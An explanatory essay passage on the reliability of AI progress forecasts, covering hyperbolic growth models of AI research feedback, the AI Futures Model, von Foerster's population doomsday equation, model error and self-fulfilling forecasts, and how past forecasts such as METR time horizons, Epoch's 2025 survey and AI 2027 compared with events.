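| Years to reach 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Years to reach 1 million | 29.8 | 13.8 | 7.5 |

After two years the highest level is only 1.5 times the lowest. Farmer and Lafond's fit implies that random shocks typically move the level of a technology improving this fast by a factor of about two over two years, so nobody could tell the three curves apart. After five years the highest level is 18 times the lowest, while shocks typically move the level by a factor of three. The data would then show which curve was right, but if *r* were 1.1, half the time until the curve reaches infinity would have passed.

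As in the earlier growth examples, an error in the starting level changes the forecast much less. When *r* is 1.1, if the starting level is 1 per cent higher than the forecaster thought, growth reaches infinity less than four days sooner. The large gaps in the table come from using different rules, whereas chaos produces large gaps between two paths that follow the same rule.

Better measurement also helps far more than it would in a chaotic system. If a forecaster knows that *r* lies between 1.09 and 1.11, the date of infinity lies between 9.1 and 11.1 years ahead. Knowing *r* ten times more precisely narrows that range tenfold, to between 9.9 and 10.1 years. In a chaotic system, the same improvement would extend the forecast by only a fixed number of days or steps.

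Unlike a starting error, an error in *r* makes date forecasts unreliable as well as level forecasts, and the error in the date grows with the milestone's distance from today's level. The three dates are within about six months of each other for a tenfold improvement but span 22 years for a millionfold improvement.

Over ten years, how far *r* is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1, though much of the debate about AI is over the latter. With *r* at 0.99, the level after ten years is about 14,000, and with *r* at 1.01 it is about 38,000. Only the second curve ever reaches infinity, and that takes a century.

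### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists usually write the growth of a technology *S* as

d*S*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* *S*^(1 − *β*)

where *R* is research effort, *λ* is how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and *S* is the efficiency of AI software. If software twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The equation then turns into the minimal model with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

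Published estimates usually give the ratio *λ*/*β*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total past research effort. (Confusingly, many authors call this ratio *r* too.) Growth is hyperbolic if the ratio is above 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *β* is 1, the exponent has the same range, which is 16 times as wide as the one in the table.

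Davidson and Houlden also assumed a ceiling on software efficiency, which keeps the level finite. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that AI research would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten.

The oldest objection to such forecasts is that returns diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first. The equation already includes this through *β*, so the dispute is about how large *β* is. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from the record of AI algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This record is hard to interpret because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. If most of the progress came from computing power, estimates from this record would be too high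 for what extra researchers can achieve without more of it.

That leads to a second objection, that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. METR's timelines model has separate exponents for labour and compute, and the midpoints of its ranges are about 0.21 for labour, 0.69 for compute and 0.65 for *β*. The model does not let AI take over all research, but if it did, and only labour grew with better software, *r* would be 1 + 0.21 − 0.65, or 0.56. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need. If that need fell in step with gains in software efficiency, compute's exponent would count too and *r* would be 1.25.

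With *r* at 0.56, the minimal model gives a 46-fold improvement in ten years, and with *r* at 1.25, the improvement becomes infinite in four. So a large part of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Past gains in efficiency don't settle this, because some ideas may work in small models and fail in large ones, and a developer can find out only by running a large experiment.

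Eth and Davidson consider a third obstacle, that training a new system from scratch takes months. If every improvement had to wait three months before it could help with research, growth would depend on the AI of three months earlier:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*t* − 0.25)^*r*

This equation never reaches infinity at a finite date, whatever the value of *r*, because growth over the next three months depends only on levels already reached, which are finite. Growth could still be extremely fast. Infinity becomes possible again if training time shrinks quickly enough as AI improves. Eth and Davidson think workarounds of this kind could keep the feedback going.

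### What drives the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same feedback in more detail. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself without human help. In the model's simulations, the last stage sometimes takes only months and sometimes stalls until developers get more computing power. The fastest cases require each doubling of ability to take less time than the one before, which happens if AI's research judgement improves faster than ideas become harder to find. This condition corresponds to *r* being above 1.

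The output varies widely. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave automated coding a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five for the first two. He gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60 per cent within three.

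Much of the uncertainty about the date of automated coding came from the time-horizon parameter that METR had criticised. In its latest version, from 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date and gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version uses three inputs: the current uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus one, and the uplift that corresponds to automated coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for these were 2, five months and 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

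The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months until automated coding |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coding needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The largest change adds less than two years. Even the shape of the curve matters little, because the target is only about four doublings away. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, the time to reach the target would fall from 21 months to 18. Part of the sensitivity METR complained about therefore came from the choice of measure, and the modellers could reduce it by choosing one closer to its target.

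But uplift is hard to measure. The survey relies on employees' own impressions, and METR thought its lower figures were underestimates because people who found AI useful were less likely to join its study.

The third method in the AI Futures Project's update extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same model of research and computing power. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased.

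METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the December version of the AI Futures Model. Two of the eight, *β* and the extra effective compute needed to automate more tasks, account for most of the spread in METR's dates. By METR's calculation, the median date of 99 per cent automation falls after 2036 only if *β* is high and automation is slow. The split between labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly. The compute bottleneck is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt forecasts of what happens after AI automates research than forecasts of when it will do so.

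Adding detail to a model also creates problems. Epoch AI, a research group with a large model of AI and the economy, warns that the model's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns. The software that solves the equations can also fail for some inputs. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change a lot, which would help reveal such failures.

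The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Such changes are hard to allow for in advance because varying a model's inputs doesn't reveal what the model leaves out.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

The most famous forecast of infinity came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster. In 1960 he and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that put infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, they had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. The curve was

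*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population in year *t*. Under this formula the growth rate is almost proportional to population, so *r* is about 2.

Their reason for expecting such growth resembles the argument about AI. Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that bacteria in ideal conditions grow exponentially, but people can think. A larger population has more ideas, which lead to better technology, which allows more people to survive, and so growth speeds up.

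The table compares the formula with what happened, using United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

After thirty years, the formula no longer described population growth, even though its forecast of the population was still within 5 per cent. Growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed, while the formula required it to keep rising. In 1990 the formula implied growth of 2.7 per cent a year, but the real rate was about 1.8. The forecast population stayed close to the real one for so long because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula predicted, which offset part of the later slowdown. Anyone who checked the growth rate would have seen the failure at least a decade before anyone who checked only the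 population.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. As child mortality fell and incomes, schooling and access to contraception rose, the average number of births per woman dropped from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. For most of the previous two thousand years, more food and better technology had mainly produced more people, so the 24 estimates contained almost no information about what rich societies would do. The formula also had to fail eventually because, by Shendruk's calculation, it implied that population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less than the length of a pregnancy.

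In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population scientist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the original paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin covers uncertainty about the constants but assumes the formula is right. The fit could not have shown that the predicted doomsday would never happen.

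Von Foerster probably knew this. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that in the 1960 paper, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to control the population like a thermostat, or "people-stat". The paper also stated explicitly that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia.

The episode shows that a feedback can operate for two thousand years and then stop. The feedback in AI research won't necessarily stop at a similar stage, because the earlier one stopped for a reason specific to human families. A developer with spare computers can run more copies of an AI researcher at any time. If something does break the pattern for AI, it is more likely to be a shortage of chips, power or data, or a political decision.

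### When different equations fit the same past

Economists have found a similar pattern in world output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to estimates of output over 12,000 years. The shocks affect later growth, so in the simulations a lucky century makes output reach infinity sooner and a bad one delays it. The model therefore gives a probability distribution over dates, with a median of 2047.

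Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. His method also shows that growth was faster than the equation predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower than predicted in recent decades. One explanation for the recent shortfall is that extra output no longer leads to a larger population, and so adds fewer researchers than it once did. AI systems that do research could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, which might make the equation more accurate again.

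The data are the weakest part. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so estimates for early periods mostly multiply a guess at population by an income close to subsistence. The curve for output therefore partly repeats von Foerster's curve for population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the evidence fits about as well with one great acceleration around the industrial revolution, followed by roughly exponential growth, which would not reach infinity at any finite date.

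An S-shaped equation gives the opposite forecast. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the number of well-known AI systems built since 1950. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough.

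Every S-curve levels off, so a sum of them must too, and fitting it to data could determine only the date. Jin and colleagues support their choice by showing that an S-curve fits a count of papers on language models better than an exponential does. But an S-curve has more adjustable constants, and its early part is almost identical to an exponential, so it will nearly always fit at least as well. Counts of systems and papers also don't measure what AI can do. METR's time horizons come closer, and by that measure progress has sped up since the supposed peak.

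### Whether small model errors ruin probability forecasts

Weather forecasters deal with chaos by predicting probabilities from an ensemble of starting states. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this remedy fails if the model's equations are even slightly wrong. Every member of the ensemble runs through the same model, so its errors affect them all in related ways, and the probabilities may be badly misleading.

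Frigg, Smith and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who uses the logistic map, 4*x*(1 − *x*), to predict a fish population. The true rule is a blend of 90 per cent logistic map and 10 per cent another formula, and the two rules never differ by more than about 0.005 in a single step. Starting from 0.3, the forecaster predicts 0.840 for the first step, and the true value is 0.837. By step 10, she predicts 0.04 and the true value is 0.35. The researchers also ran clusters of starting points through both rules. After a few steps, the forecaster gave high probabilities to populations that hardly ever occurred, and when she set betting odds by her model, she tended to go bankrupt.

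They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and think it undermines projections of local climate decades ahead, such as those the British government published in 2009 for squares 25 kilometres wide. A small error in a constant can sometimes change long-run statistics as well. With 3.82 in place of 4, the logistic map is chaotic, but with 3.83 it settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. A forecaster who used 3.82 when the true value was 3.83 would give substantial probability to values that never occur once the map has settled.

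Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that one example cannot support such a general conclusion. To match the butterfly effect, Frigg and Smith would have to show that most small changes to a model make its forecasts diverge quickly. The theorems they appeal to concern whether the complete pattern of paths in one system corresponds to the pattern in another. Two systems whose patterns don't correspond can still give nearly the same forecasts over any period of practical interest. Winsberg developed this reply mathematically with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019).

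Weather forecasting supports the reply. Every weather model simplifies clouds and leaves out small eddies, yet ECMWF's ensemble forecasts beat climatology more than three weeks ahead. Forecasters can also compare their probabilities with thousands of outcomes and correct them. Frigg and Smith's warning is stronger where forecasters can't make such checks, as with transformative AI.

Smooth growth models have no folding, so a small error in their equations does not ruin the forecast within a few steps, as it does for the fish. But von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years was useless even though his equation involved no chaos. A forecaster can partly protect herself against a wrong equation by combining several different ones and keeping some probability for causes that none of them includes. One member of the AI Futures Project allowed for such causes when the model gave a 70 per cent chance of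 automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. The size of such a correction is a guess, but making one is still better than leaving the model's figures alone, which amounts to guessing that the correction should be zero.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts of AI, unlike forecasts of storms, can change what they predict, because governments, companies and investors react to them. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. If governments adopted the plan partly because the scenario alarmed them, the scenario would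 have helped to make its own forecast wrong.

People's reactions to a forecast can also make it come true. Investors who expect transformative AI soon may pay for more data centres, which bring it closer. For decades, chip makers likewise set shared targets using Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years.

Public forecasts can sometimes be accurate despite such reactions. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can often allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose a milestone would arrive in 5 years if nobody reacted, but governments respond to any published forecast under 15 years by delaying the milestone by half the difference. A forecast of 5 years causes a delay of 5 years, so the milestone arrives in 10. A forecast of 10 years causes a delay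 of 2.5 years, so it arrives in 7.5. But a forecast of 8⅓ years causes a delay of 3⅓ years, so the milestone arrives when predicted.

This works because governments react gradually. Suppose instead that they delay the milestone by 10 years, but only if the forecast is under 8 years. A forecast under 8 years then leads to arrival in 15 years, and a forecast of 8 years or more leads to arrival in 5, so no published forecast can be right. Political decisions often have thresholds like this. Even when governments react gradually, the forecaster has to know how they will respond, and she has less evidence about that than about the growth of computing power.

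A forecaster can avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast, which states what will happen under a particular policy. In 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to give dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, partly because its forecasters had been treating possible slowdowns inconsistently. METR also makes its forecast conditional, expecting any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

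Suppose a model predicts that an AI milestone will be reached in 2030 if nobody intervenes and in 2040 under an international agreement, and the chance of an agreement is 30 per cent. The average date is 2033, but the model doesn't predict the milestone for that year under either policy. Someone who disagrees about the chance of an agreement can still use the two conditional dates, and a government deciding whether to sign the agreement needs both dates.

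Conditional forecasts can also compare policies. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. An estimated delay may be more reliable than the dates, because some errors, such as a wrong figure for today's uplift, affect the dates with and without the policy similarly and partly cancel. Lifland still describes the uncertainty as high, and errors in how the forecasting model treats older AI systems would not cancel.

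Forecasting what happens "if governments slow AI down" can mean describing the plausible futures in which they intervene or estimating the effect of intervening, and the two lead to different forecasts. Governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly and frightening people, so powerful AI might arrive earlier in the futures where they intervene than in the rest, even though every intervention delays it. To estimate the effect of a policy, a forecaster has to compare futures that are alike in everything except the policy.

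Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met. Anthropic's six-week training delay already breaks the condition that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, though it is too short to matter much. But if governments imposed a slowdown of several years, a forecaster could blame any missed milestone on it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also predicting things that a slowdown would affect less, such as how much a given amount of computing power improves a model, and by stating in advance how long a delay must be to void the forecast.

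## What past AI forecasts got wrong, and why

Past errors can help show what limits AI forecasts, because different limits produce different errors. Forecasters who share a wrong growth rate or a wrong model will mostly err in the same direction. If AI development were chaotic, errors would fall on both sides of the truth, grow with lead time and then level off. If a quantity simply grows fast, with some noise, forecasts of its level get worse with lead time, but forecasts of when it will reach a given level stay fairly good. Measuring each miss both as a ratio of forecast to actual value and as a length of time helps tell these patterns apart.

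### Computing power and task length

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months over the longer period from 2010 to 2024. Extending the 2018 rate for six years would have predicted growth of about 2.4 million-fold, whereas a doubling time of 5.5 months gives about 9,000-fold. The same error would have predicted a thousandfold rise in 34 months instead of 55.

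Outsiders can no longer easily check forecasts of how large AI training runs will be, because developers disclose so little. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. At the trend rate, the largest run should have grown about 4.5-fold in a year, but the two could not rule out that a larger run had taken place.

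By contrast, METR's measured time horizons rose faster than their long-run trend. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, at about an hour. Horizons had doubled every seven months over the previous six years, which implied about 2.4 hours for a model released nine months later. Claude Opus 4.5 came out around then, and METR measured its horizon at nearly five hours, but the margin of error was too wide for this one result to refute the slower trend.

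Some evidence already pointed to a faster trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's later revision of its figures, the original report noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported this. The later estimate for models from 2025 was about 3.5 months. A doubling time of 3.5 to 4 months implied a horizon of five to six hours for Claude Opus 4.5, close to what METR measured.

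A forecaster in the spring of 2025 therefore had to choose between extrapolating from six years of slower growth and from about a year of faster growth. Longer records usually gave better forecasts for the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, but here the shorter record did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd admits that he could not tell at the time whether the faster trend would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two. This was a reasonable hedge, but it meant those forecasts would be too low if the faster trend continued.

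### Forecasts one year ahead

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the most complete public test of short-range AI forecasts, compares the year's results with the median predictions of 421 people. Most of them had heard of the survey through social media or an AI newsletter.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts set the level of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
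| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

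The benchmark forecasts were good, even though some respondents answered before the survey listed the scores of o3, an OpenAI model that had just raised the record on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 per cent. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. An outdated starting figure and an underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold during 2025, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure.

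If revenue grew steadily through 2025, it passed $16 billion in early August, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.9 in revenue but only about five months in time. When revenue grows this fast, a small error in timing produces a large error in revenue, and chaos isn't needed to explain the miss.

Forecasts about risk did worse. The survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50 per cent every time. But three related questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved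 because OpenAI dropped the category.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this by 2030 did about as well on the questions for 2025 as those who expected it later, so one year of results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term view. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean for the rest of the economy.

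### Tournaments and panels

The main record of forecasts with longer lead times comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well across these 38 questions, which covered AI, energy, weapons and other subjects.

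Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that superforecasters gave the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups seem to have expected slower progress, especially superforecasters. But averaging only over events that happened exaggerates the error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events a 10 per cent chance should expect one of them to happen, and she will look badly wrong if judged on that event alone.

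The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. It collects forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened.

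| Quantity | Forecast | What happened | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 | More than a year |
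| FrontierMath | 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further below the actual results. However, his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 now looks too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or output.

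The FrontierMath forecast reverses the usual pattern of fast growth, in which a small error in timing produces a large error in level. If scores stay near their ceiling, Todd's figure for 2030 will be almost exactly right, although AI reached it more than three years early. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so errors in its predicted level shrink as it approaches that ceiling, even if forecasters badly misjudged the pace. For benchmarks of this kind, errors in the date are therefore more informative than errors in the score.

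People also misread low percentage scores. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. An extreme example is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

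*AI 2027* and the survey for 2025 contain no forecast of this rise because both came before the index. The index also had no earlier results to extrapolate from. Applying the doubling time of METR's horizons, 3.5 to 4 months, would have given a forecast of 21 to 29 per cent, which is too low, though much closer than assuming a gain of a few points a year. But a suitable doubling time is easy to pick in hindsight, and in October 2025 there was little reason to expect freelance work to follow the trend in software tasks.

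### Predictions of when AI will match people

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have a long history and a poor reputation. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions were much like earlier ones that had already failed.

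If forecasters predict a similar wait whatever decade they write in, their answers probably depend more on what feels like a comfortable distance than on AI. This is a failure of method, and it is little evidence of how predictable the date was. Brundage (2015) reviewed the literature in *Modeling Progress in AI* and found that quantitative technology forecasts tend to beat qualitative ones, short-range forecasts tend to beat long-range ones, and, in AI, predictions from explicit models tend to beat intuition.

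In 1993 Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence in about thirty years, longer than the usual 15 to 25. It had not arrived by 2023, at least in the sense he meant, but he also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range is still open. If it arrived in 2028, 35 years after his prediction, his central date would be off by five years. An error that small would be impressive in a single forecast chosen in advance, but less so in one that people remember because it came close, since at least one of dozens of predictors was likely to be nearly right.

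Surveys avoid this problem by asking many people. In the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first "general AI system" on the forecasting website Metaculus moved even further, from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. In about 6 years, the expected wait fell from 42 years to 6.

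Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the revisions are informative. A forecaster who uses her evidence well can't predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she would revise now. If anything, her median date should move later with each year the milestone doesn't arrive. The median instead moved thirty years earlier, which suggests that the forecasters of 2020 had the wrong rate or the wrong model. But the shift may reflect only a few large surprises, and the participants on Metaculus also changed over those years.

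Researchers' forecasts for a related milestone seem to have been decades too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd describes, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. If so, the forecast wait was about 17 times as long as the actual one. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

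Todd was wrong partly because he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly. But he also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have corrected this second error, which was about how one capability relates to another. METR's automation model is vulnerable to the same kind of error, as is every date forecast that needs a rule to connect a measurable level to a milestone.

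### How AI 2027 compared with events

Most of the predictions so far underestimated the speed of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) overestimated it, at least for its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked each of its numerical predictions against the real pace of progress. They estimated that overall progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

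The individual results behind that total differ widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after a company reached that valuation in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

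The total also depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. To keep it from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a pace of 0.75, and their median is 0.84. For time horizons, the pace was 0.66 against the curve published with the scenario but 1.04 against a central run of the underlying model, because the published curve contained an error.

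At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 0.75 because of newer data, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. These dates would be later if the calculation allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, as their original grading did.

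If events run later than a scenario predicted, that alone doesn't show that the forecasters were biased. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. When a distribution has a long tail on the late side, the event will come after the most likely year more often than not. A reader who treats such a scenario as a median forecast will therefore usually find it too early, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

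Their expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures gives several reasons for the change. Two of them are that he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and that he had lowered the horizon he thought automated coding would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of human work to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so it may account for more than a third of the change.

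A much larger surprise came seven months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model's forecasts had given this a chance of less than 4 per cent. They all now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

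An event with a 4 per cent chance will sometimes happen, but it is more likely that either the model or the new estimate was wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. He argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also says METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, so it should not persuade anyone who expects progress to stall for lack of data from other kinds of work. Faster progress towards the milestone cannot settle that dispute, which is about what happens afterwards.

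### Whether progress sped up in 2026

The clearest recent break in a trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published results for 13 models on a sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

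Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as more than five years at the old one. A forecaster who extended the old trend in February would therefore have been wrong about the loss in November and about when it would reach that level. Her error would have come from the change in rate, not from noise or a poor measurement of the last model before the break.

Why it changed is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research and spare computing power in a few months. If so, much of the jump is a delayed return to trend. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate rather than seven times. Extending the new line into 2027 may then overestimate progress.

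The measurements may also be partly to blame. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

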